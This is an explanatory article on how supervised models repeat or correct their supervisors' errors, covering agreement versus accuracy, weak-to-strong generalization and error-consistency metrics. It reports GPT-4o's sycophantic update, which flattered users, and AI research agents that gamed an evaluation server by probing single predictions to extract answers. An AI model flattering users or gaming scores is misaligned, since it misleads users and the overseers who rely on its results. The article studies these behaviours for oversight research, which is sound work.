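# Detecting When a Model Agrees More with Its Supervisor than with the Truth

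## What does it mean for a model to agree more with its supervisor than with the truth?

Most machine-learning models learn from answers they are given. To build a spam filter, for example, a team collects emails, has people or another program label each one "spam" or "not spam", and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The source of the labels is the *supervisor*, and the model is the *student*. The correct answers are the *ground truth*, whether or not anyone knows them. Supervisors make mistakes, and a student can learn those mistakes. More surprisingly, it can also be right on items where the supervisor was wrong. Researchers try to tell these two outcomes apart and measure how far a given model has gone in either direction.

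A supervisor can be a person, a weaker or stronger AI model, a reward model (a model that predicts which outputs people will rate highly), or a user who voices an opinion during a conversation. The definitions are easiest to understand if the supervisor is thought of as a source of labels.

This distinction applies only when the question has a right answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tumours, which are either present or not, with humour, which depends on who hears the joke. For humour, the only goal is to match the raters, because there is no separate truth to compare with.

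### A fallible examiner

One examiner marks all of a trainee bookkeeper's practice papers. She knows her job but has one rule wrong. When a firm pays to install a new machine, she books the cost as an everyday expense, but under the accounting standard it should be added to the value of the machine. She gives the trainee a mark each time he follows her rule and takes one away each time he follows the standard. After enough papers, he answers as she would. If she also marks the final exam, he scores higher than a classmate who learned the correct rule from the textbook, and no one can tell why from the marks.

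Real examiners are fallible too. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira) compared examiners' marks in school exams in England with the "definitive" marks senior examiners had set for the same answers. The chance that a candidate received the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. Part of that spread is not error, since an essay can deserve more than one mark. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

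Something similar happens between AI models. Large language models label text well but cost a lot to run, so developers use one to label a collection of documents and then train a small, cheap model on those labels. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) did this in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* to train models to find names of people, places, diseases and the like in text. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of real names found with the share of claimed names that are real. On the NoiseBench dataset, the large model scored 83.5 and the small model trained on its labels scored 84.4. With clean labels, the small model scored 94.8. Across all four of their datasets, the small model scored within about three points of its supervisor, the large model, and would have scored 9 to 17 points higher with clean labels.

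Two models can both score 84 and be wrong about different names, so matching scores don't prove that they make the same mistakes. But copying would produce a student that stops close to its supervisor's level even though it can do much better, so that result is a good reason to look at the individual errors.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

Merdjanovska and colleagues could see the shortfall because they tested against clean labels. Usually a team has no separate clean set. It labels one dataset, trains on most of it and tests on the rest, so the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. The resulting score is called accuracy, but it measures *agreement*, the share of items on which student and supervisor give the same answer.

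Resnick and colleagues give a small example of the problem. Suppose the labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them because it disagrees with every wrong label. A second classifier reproduces every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the items. It is right only 80% of the time, but it also scores 90%. No amount of test data with the same kind of labels would show which classifier is better.

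The problem is no smaller when the supervisor grades free-form answers instead of supplying an answer key. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then used those three models to judge the students against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini were paired, each judge gave its own student a higher win rate than the two judges' average for that student, by about 24% when the student was Mistral-7B and 28% when it was Qwen-2.5-14B. The effect nearly vanished between GPT-4o and LLaMA, so it is common but not universal. The prompts were open-ended and came without correct answers, so the experiment shows a preference for the judge's own student but can't show which judge was more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related preference for models whose mistakes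 resemble the judge's.

The fallible examiner can also be software. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade solutions to programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and 59.4% of those audited had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. One group of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to pass because they had picked up details like that name, which doesn't make them better at fixing bugs.

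In April 2025 ChatGPT's users in effect both supervised the model and tested it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before the release OpenAI tried the new version on a small group of users, judging it by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the results looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

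OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem, not the clicks alone. It also had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to move toward a user's view further than the user's evidence warrants. Still, a test that rewards the same behavior as the training was unlikely to reveal the problem.

### The arithmetic

Five quantities are enough to describe the situation:

- *supervisor accuracy*, w: the share of all items that the supervisor gets right;
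- *student accuracy*, s: the share of all items that the student gets right;
- *agreement*, a: the share of all items on which the two give the same answer;
- *repeat rate*, r: of the items the supervisor gets wrong, the share on which the student gives the same wrong answer;
- *correction rate*, c: of the items the supervisor gets wrong, the share on which the student is right.

Split the items into those the supervisor gets right, a share w, and those it gets wrong, a share 1 − w. Where the supervisor is right, let the student match it on a fraction k. Each of those matches counts toward agreement and toward accuracy alike. Where the supervisor is wrong, a repeated mistake counts only toward agreement, and a correction counts only toward accuracy. So

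$$a = wk + (1-w)\,r, \qquad s = wk + (1-w)\,c,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$a - s = (1-w)(r-c).$$

Agreement exceeds accuracy exactly when the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes more often than it corrects them. The fraction k cancels, so the gap between agreement and accuracy doesn't depend on how well the student learned the supervisor's correct answers. The left-hand side, a − s, is the amount by which a test with the supervisor's labels overstates the student's accuracy (or understates it, if negative).

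Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no items and the supervisor is right on 700. The student agrees with it on 665 of those 700. The student repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and corrects the other 120. Its agreement with the supervisor is (665 + 180) / 1,000, or 84.5%, and its accuracy is (665 + 120) / 1,000, or 78.5%. The identity gives the same six-point gap: 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06.

Now leave everything as it was but let the student repeat only 90 of the 300 mistakes.

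| | 180 repeats | 90 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the supervisor is right (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Repeats the supervisor's mistake (of 300) | 180 | 90 |
| Corrects the supervisor's mistake (of 300) | 120 | 210 |
| Agreement, a | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy, s | 78.5% | 87.5% |
| a − s | +6 points | −12 points |

Agreement now falls by nine points while accuracy rises by nine, because on yes/no items every repeat that disappears becomes a correction. A team with only the supervisor's labels would see 84.5% agreement against 75.5% and pick the student with 180 repeats, which is nine points less accurate.

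With more than two possible answers, the student can also give a different wrong answer from the supervisor's. Then r and c may not add up to 1, but the identity still holds because such an answer counts toward neither agreement nor accuracy.

People sometimes rely on a weaker sign, agreement above the *supervisor's* accuracy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They often found agreement noticeably above supervisor accuracy and took it to mean that the student imitates some of the errors. That inference holds, because the supervisor's correct answers can contribute at most its accuracy, w, to the agreement, a. Anything above w must come from repeated mistakes, and the repeat rate is at least (a − w) / (1 − w). But the sign doesn't show that a student agrees more with its supervisor than with the truth.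 In the right-hand column of the table, agreement is 75.5% and supervisor accuracy is 70%, yet the student is right far more often than it agrees with its supervisor. The absence of the sign proves little either, since a student that matched only 600 of the 700 correct labels and repeated 90 mistakes would have an agreement of 69%, just under the supervisor's 70%.

The relevant comparison is between a and s. Burns and colleagues also report a few settings in which agreement fell below student accuracy, all with a training method that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. In those settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it was trained on.

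The same arithmetic applies to evaluating medical tests and satellite maps, because their reference data contain errors too. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that measured accuracy is commonly too low when the classifier's errors are unrelated to those in the reference, and too high when the two sets of errors coincide strongly. In one of his simulations, a classifier no better than chance shares the errors of a reference that is wrong on 30% of cases. With w = 0.7, r = 1 and c = 0, the identity gives this classifier a measured accuracy of 80%.

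The gap can be positive or negative in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on a multiple-choice test, using the answers of another model, the judge, as the key. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and understated the scores of more accurate ones. This means the less accurate models repeated the judge's mistakes more often than they corrected them, and the more accurate models did the reverse.

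### Three ways to share a mistake

A model in that grading exercise could share the judge's wrong answers without having learned from the judge. The repeat rate counts shared wrong answers whatever their cause, and they have at least three possible causes.

One cause is *copying learned in training*. The supervisor's labels contained a mistake, and the student learned it and now gives the wrong answer even when nobody mentions the supervisor or its views. The trainee bookkeeper is in this position. The extreme case is what alignment researchers call a human simulator, a model that reports what its human judge would conclude. If copying is the cause, training the same model on better labels should remove the mistake. The clean-label comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues is a test of this kind, though it compares total scores rather than individual errors.

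Another is *deferring to a view stated in the prompt*. Here the model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one because a user has asserted it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. It calls echoing the user's claim sycophantic agreement if the claim is false and genuine agreement if it is true. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, because otherwise a model that can't subtract would look sycophantic. An easy check for deference is therefore to remove the user's opinion, ask again, and see whether the model gives the right answer.

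Finally, a model can be *wrong for its own reasons*. Some questions are misleading, and a student may give the same wrong answer as its supervisor without having learned anything from it. On one set of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, matched on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared training data might explain some of this agreement, but it is not the kind of label copying that matters here.

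This matters even more on yes/no items, because two wrong answers to the same item always match. In the running example, a student that guessed at random on the supervisor's 300 mistakes would repeat about 150 of them. The 180 repeats that looked like heavy copying are only about 30 more than expected by chance.

The causes can also contribute to each other. In the GPT-4o case, training included users' approval, and the resulting model was more inclined to go along with whatever its current user said. Neither label alone covers this learned habit of deferring.

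### With and without the correct answers

How much of this we can measure depends on whether we have correct answers. If we do, we can calculate w, s, a, r and c by counting. We don't need correct answers for every item, because a small set of carefully checked answers, or *trusted labels*, can stand in for the ground truth. Exam boards already work this way. Rhead and colleagues describe how the boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile, without telling the examiner which ones they are. These answers typically make up about 5% of the pile. The senior examiners' definitive marks are sometimes wrong, so the reliability of trusted labels depends on how carefully they were checked.

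Without correct answers, a person who has the supervisor's labels and the student's outputs can measure little beyond how often the two agree. In the running example with 180 repeats, they match on 845 items and differ on 155. Even if a reliable source adds that the supervisor is right on 700 items, the student's accuracy could be anything from 54.5%, if the supervisor is right in every mismatch, to 85.5%, if the student is.

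Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this situation arises. Resnick and colleagues concede that there is no theoretically justified best way to evaluate against human labels when a question has an objective answer, all errors are equally serious and no true labels exist. They consider this combination uncommon. Burns and colleagues expect to lack ground truth for any task that a superhuman model solves and humans cannot evaluate, so the combination would become normal if such tasks multiply.

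Some shared errors can be detected without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a falsehood, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. But if both accept only the false claim, then without labels their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

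## How much do models trained by a weaker supervisor copy its mistakes?

Students repeat their supervisors' mistakes at very different rates. In one small experiment with handwritten digits, a student repeated more than 90% of its supervisor's mistakes. In the best results with language models, students repeated fewer than half. The supervisor in this section is always another model, which makes these rates easy to measure because researchers can have a model label any amount of data whose correct answers they already know.

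### Matching the supervisor is harder than it sounds

Much of the early evidence comes from *knowledge distillation*, a technique for training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The supervisor, called the teacher, gives a probability for every possible answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. The teacher is normally the better model, so developers want the student to match it. They mostly judged the result by the student's accuracy, and could easily take a good score as a sign that the student had learned what the teacher knew.

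In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured *fidelity*, how closely the student matches the teacher's predictions, separately from *generalization*, how well the student does on new data. One measure of fidelity is how often the two agree. They first trained a teacher on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and it was right about 85% of the time. The teacher then labeled a large collection of images to train an identical network. With enough images, this student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test items. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of the items and the student disagreed with it on less than 1%, so the student must have repeated about 93% or more of the teacher's mistakes.

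With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, however, agreement stayed below 80%, even though student and teacher again had the same design. When the student had little data to learn from, it was more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added images, agreement rose and accuracy fell. This makes sense, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly can't be more accurate than it. When the researchers instead used the averaged predictions of three networks as the teacher, which were much more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

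Stanton and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the difficulty of the optimization, so it doesn't show that the student had spotted the teacher's errors. In a further test, a student still matched its teacher on only 83% of its own training images after 5,000 passes through them. When they started the student with weights close enough to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%, so the network could represent a perfect copy that ordinary training didn't find.

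Total agreement also mixes right answers with wrong ones. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured agreement on each separately across more than 4,000 trained models. They compared each student with two kinds of control that had learned nothing from the teacher, one trained independently from the same starting weights and the other distilled from a dummy teacher that gave every answer equal probability. Distillation often made the student barely more like the teacher than the controls were. Where it made a substantial difference, the extra agreement fell disproportionately on the teacher's mistakes. In one image experiment, agreement on the items the teacher got wrong rose by about 12 points over the best control, far more than on the items it got right.

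Part of this lopsidedness probably arises because two competent models already agree on most items that one of them gets right, so extra agreement has to come largely from the errors. Still, the students copied the teacher's errors even though they were also learning, in varying proportions, from the correct labels. The students with the dummy teacher were often the most accurate, which suggests that much of the benefit of distillation comes from the softer training targets and not from anything the teacher has learned.

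*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely distilled language models resemble their teachers and how well they perform. This suggests that agreement is a poor measure of quality for language models too.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues turned the usual arrangement round and made the supervisor much weaker than the student. They wanted to know what might happen when humans have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the human. The experiment runs as follows:

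1. Take a task with known correct answers and train a small pretrained model on some of them. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh set of examples.
3. Train a larger pretrained model on those labels alone. This model is the student.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers for comparison. This copy is the *ceiling student*.
5. Test all three against correct answers.

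If the student beats its supervisor, *weak-to-strong generalization* has occurred. The experimenters express its size as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as a student trained on correct answers. The supervisor in the running example is right on 70% of items, and the student with 180 repeats is right on 78.5%. If the ceiling student reaches 90%, this student has gained 8.5 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.425.

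Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of tasks. The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. The raters are themselves fallible supervisors, so "accuracy" in reward modeling means agreement with them.

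Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given chess supervisor, the PGR fell as the student got larger. Results were worst on reward modeling, where the PGR was about 10% and almost never passed 20%.

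These results were encouraging because the student did better than its labels, even though the plain training method only trains it to match them. They were also worrying for the usual way of training assistants with human ratings. If human supervision of much stronger models works like the reward-modeling experiment, it will fail to bring out most of what those models could do.

### How many mistakes did the students repeat?

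A student can recover half the gap and still repeat many of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor separately on the items the supervisor got right and on those it got wrong. The repeat rate is the agreement on the items the supervisor got wrong.

The results were published as graphs, so the figures here are rough readings for the language tasks. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of every 100 items. A mid-sized student agrees with it on about 90% of those 60 and about 70% of the other 40, so it matches 54 right answers, repeats 28 mistakes and corrects 12. The student is right on 66 items, six more than its supervisor, but it agrees with the supervisor on 82. Of the student's 34 errors, 28 are also the supervisor's. The student would surely have got some of those 28 wrong anyway, so 28 is an upper limit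 on the number it copied.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. This surprised the experimenters, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, including wrong ones. As student size increased, agreement with the supervisor fell most steeply on the items where the supervisor was wrong. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modeling. The experimenters suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Their tests with artificial errors indicate that the kind of error also matters.

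Longer training had the opposite effect. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first *epoch*, a single pass through the training data. The students probably learned the task first and then the supervisor's habits, which carried over to new examples. Memorizing the training examples, the usual form of overfitting, is a less likely explanation because the students had seen each example at most once.

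A team that knew the correct answers could stop training when accuracy peaked, which raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and about 15 points on language tasks compared with training to the end. A team with only the supervisor's labels could stop when agreement with those labels on held-out examples no longer improved. On the language tasks, this left the PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at peak accuracy. Agreement can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop has the same problem as using them for testing, described earlier.

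It is unclear how far this carries over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues note that their students had no special practice in predicting what a small model would say, but future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, including errors. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be easier than copying a small model, so the experiments may understate the problem.

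### Training the student to hold to its own answers

Plain training penalizes the student each time it departs from a label, whether or not the label is right. Burns and colleagues tried to weaken that pressure with an *auxiliary confidence loss*. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and theirs has two parts:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

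Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and *f*<sub>w</sub> is the supervisor's. The term with a hat is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and the student's own rounded answer, with α as the weight on the student's. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to no, or 0. Under plain training, the target is 0.7, so the student moves towards yes. With α at 0.75, the value the experimenters used for their largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the student moves slightly further towards no, against the supervisor's label.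 α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominate at the beginning.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method worked best in the few settings mentioned earlier where agreement fell below the student's accuracy. In those settings, the student's repeat rate was below one half, so on these yes/no questions it corrected more mistakes than it repeated.

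The method reinforces the student's answer whether it is right or wrong, so it can help only where the student's answers already tend to be more accurate than its supervisor's. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and hurt performance on some datasets, including ones where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The rounding also relies on some outside knowledge, because the experimenters set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as yes, which suits datasets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. This balancing made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few.

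Other remedies worked on other tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each labeling data for a somewhat larger one, which helped the largest students most. This method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

### Later attempts

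EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and a Llama 3 model of 8 billion as student. Four of its 25 datasets were uninformative because every model was almost perfect on them, but the PGR was positive on the other 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This does little to refute the original result, because the method had also shown little effect there at comparable model sizes. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not consistently improve performance. Discarding the labels that clashed most with the student's internal representations did worse than plain training.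 EleutherAI's researchers concluded that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, students trained by a weak supervisor still did worse than students trained on correct labels. It proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which the original students did worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached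 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of their methods compare each label with evidence from the student. One, which scored 0.78, starts with the student's preferences before any training. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with features such as the supervisor's confidence, then combines this estimate with the student's preference to produce a corrected label. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the corrected label depends mostly on the student's preference.

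The agents had no correct answers in their workspaces, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back each time. This meant they were choosing among methods with the help of the ground truth. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the kind of data developers use to select a method. A real team with only a weak supervisor would have no such server.

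The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained many copies from different random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some extracted answers from the server by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR went up, which revealed the right answer. They did this for the five test items they were least sure about. In mathematics, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had anticipated none of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

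A better test of the agents' ideas is a dataset they had not worked on. The team applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker on code.

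The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. They think it failed because the larger model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels, at least when the model had to choose between A and B in a single step. One trial is not enough to tell whether the agents' ideas can work on large models. So far, the near-complete recovery has been shown for one pair of small models, with partial success on new tasks.

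### What PGR leaves out

The Anthropic study reports PGR and no repeat rates, and it is impossible to work out one from the other. A student improves on its supervisor by correcting mistakes, and it loses ground by getting items wrong that the supervisor had right. PGR depends only on the balance. In the table below, A is the student with 180 repeats from the running example, B is another student of the same supervisor, and the ceiling student is again at 90%:

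| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes corrected (of 300) | 120 | 210 |
| Supervisor's right answers lost (of 700) | 35 | 125 |
| Net gain in right answers | 85 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Repeat rate | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 84.5% | 66.5% |

Student A usually agrees with its supervisor, including on most of the supervisor's mistakes. Student B repeats half as many of those mistakes but makes many new ones. Better labels would probably help A more, while B may need more training or a clearer description of the task.

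The student's accuracy limits the repeat rate, because every repeated mistake is also a mistake by the student. The repeat rate can't exceed (1 − s) / (1 − w), which is 72% for a student at 78.5% accuracy and 42% for one at 87.5%. A very accurate student therefore can't be copying many mistakes, but a student with a middling PGR could be copying heavily or not at all.

A PGR of 0 is ambiguous in the same way. As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. A student also has a PGR of 0 if it corrects 100 of its supervisor's mistakes but gets 100 questions wrong that the supervisor got right.

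PGR also depends on the ceiling student. If the ceiling in the table were 80% instead of 90%, both students would have a PGR of 0.85 even though neither had changed. PGR divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies measurement errors. A one-point error in measuring the student changes PGR by 0.1 when the gap is ten points and by 0.5 when it is two points.

Finally, PGR requires ground-truth labels both to train the ceiling student and to test all three models. A modest set may be enough for testing, but training can take thousands, and a team that had that many would have little reason to use a weak supervisor. The repeat rate requires ground-truth labels only for testing.

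## When student and supervisor make the same mistake, was it copied?

In rough figures from the weak-to-strong experiment, 28 of the student's 34 errors were on questions its supervisor also got wrong. Two readers argued over that number in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional debate about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. One counted all 28 as mistakes learned from the supervisor and concluded that copying was already the main thing holding the student back. The other objected that this assumes a student trained without the supervisor's errors would get all 28 questions right, which there is no reason to expect.

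Two models with similar designs probably share some quirks, as well as finding the same questions hard. The supervisor here learned from correct labels, so a student of the same size that also learned from correct labels would be almost the same model. It would make most of the same mistakes without seeing any of the supervisor's labels.

The same objection applies to the trend with size. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students may be better at resisting wrong labels, but a more capable model would miss fewer of those questions anyway. The paper's agreement graphs can't separate the two explanations because they don't show how often a student trained on correct labels makes the same mistakes.

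### Comparing with the ceiling student

The missing comparison is easy to add, because the experiment already includes a ceiling student, which has seen none of the supervisor's labels. Its repeat rate shows how many of the supervisor's mistakes this kind of model makes without copying them.

In the running example, suppose the ceiling student repeats 75 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, against the student's 180.

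| | Student | Ceiling student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | 180 | 75 | 105 |
| Wrong where the supervisor is right (of 700) | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| All errors | 215 | 100 | 115 |

The student repeated 180 of the supervisor's mistakes. The same model would have repeated 75 if trained on correct labels, so training on the supervisor's labels added a net 105.

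The 105 is a net figure because the two students may miss different items. If the student corrects 20 of the ceiling student's 75 errors, it must repeat 125 mistakes that the ceiling student avoids. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two ceiling students trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some items. Averaging the repeat rates of several ceiling students gives a steadier baseline.

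Wrong labels can also make a student worse in general, and on yes/no items, any extra error on an item the supervisor got wrong counts as a repeat. A student that had simply become worse everywhere would also have missed many more of the items the supervisor got right, but this one missed only 10 more than the ceiling student (second row of the table). This isn't conclusive, because the supervisor's mistakes are probably on harder items, where any damage would show more. A better check would be to train a third student on labels with the same number of errors scattered at random.

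Goel, Strüber and colleagues come close to this control in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, using 15 of the language tasks from the original experiment and EleutherAI's open-model setup. They also trained a ceiling version of each student. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling student got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels averaged 71.9% accuracy. On the remaining 28.1%, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer, although the same model could learn the right one.

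Their average accuracies give an estimate of how much this matters. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions and the ceiling students on 86.3%. The paper also gives 89.2% as the accuracy possible if a student used all the knowledge in both models. If that is the share of questions that at least one of them got right, both were wrong on 10.8%, which is about half of the 20.8% that the supervisors got wrong.

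The 28.1% applies to the other half, so it comes to about 3% of all questions. The trained students were wrong on 17.5% of all questions, so by this estimate only about one in six of their errors was a supervisor's mistake that the ceiling student avoided. This strongly supports the objection, at least for these models. But Goel and colleagues trained the students with the confidence loss, which makes a student stick to its own answers, so plain training might have produced more copying.

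The comparison also picks up correct answers that the student learned from the supervisor. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling student was wrong, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passing from the supervisor, but some of it may be luck, since a second ceiling student would also get some of those yes/no questions right.

### Swapping the supervisor

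A ceiling student needs correct labels for a whole training set, but we can test for the supervisor's influence without any correct labels. Two supervisors that make different mistakes label the same examples, and we train a separate copy of the student on each supervisor's labels. A mistake that comes from one supervisor should appear only in the student trained on that supervisor's labels.

In an invented example, two supervisors, Red and Blue, give different answers on 200 of 1,000 yes/no test items. The student trained by Red gives Red's answer on 150 of the 200, and the student trained by Blue gives Red's answer on 70. If the supervisor made no difference, these two numbers would be about equal, so the choice of supervisor changed a net 80 answers. Someone who had trained only Red's student might attribute all 150 matches to Red's labels, even though the same model matches Red on 70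 items when trained on Blue's labels.

Comparing two students that Red trained from different random starting points would show how much of the 80 could be due to chance. Li and colleagues used a similar crossed design with GPT-4o and Gemini, but measured which student each judge preferred, not which mistakes each student made.

The swap shows that the student's answers depend on its supervisor, but not which supervisor is right. Either Red or Blue is correct on each of the 200 disputed items, and the counts are the same whichever it is. If Red is right on 180 of them, Red's student has mostly learned something useful, but if Red is right on only 20, it has mostly learned Red's mistakes. Trusted labels for a sample of the disputed items would show roughly how often each supervisor is right.

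The test can't detect mistakes that Red and Blue share, because both students learn from the same wrong label. The swap therefore works best with supervisors that differ a lot, such as those trained on different data. Two small models from the same family might disagree too rarely for the test to reveal much.

### Correcting for chance

Both of these tests require training new models, which is often impossible because the models are finished and their developers haven't published the training data. Researchers can then only compare the models' answers and check whether they are wrong on the same questions more often than expected by chance, given their accuracies.

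Simple overlap, the share of items that student and supervisor both get right or both get wrong, can't show whether the student copied its supervisor's mistakes, because it is high for any two accurate models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated. Their overlap is still 90.5%.

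*Error consistency* removes this effect. It comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which applied a standard measure of agreement between raters, Cohen's kappa, to patterns of right and wrong answers. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy and s the student's. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on a share sw of items and both wrong on a share (1 − s)(1 − w), so the expected overlap is

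$$c_{\text{exp}} = sw + (1-s)(1-w).$$

The observed overlap, c<sub>obs</sub>, is the share of items on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the two are always right and wrong together. A value of 0 means they are right and wrong together as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would be, and a negative value means this happens less often.

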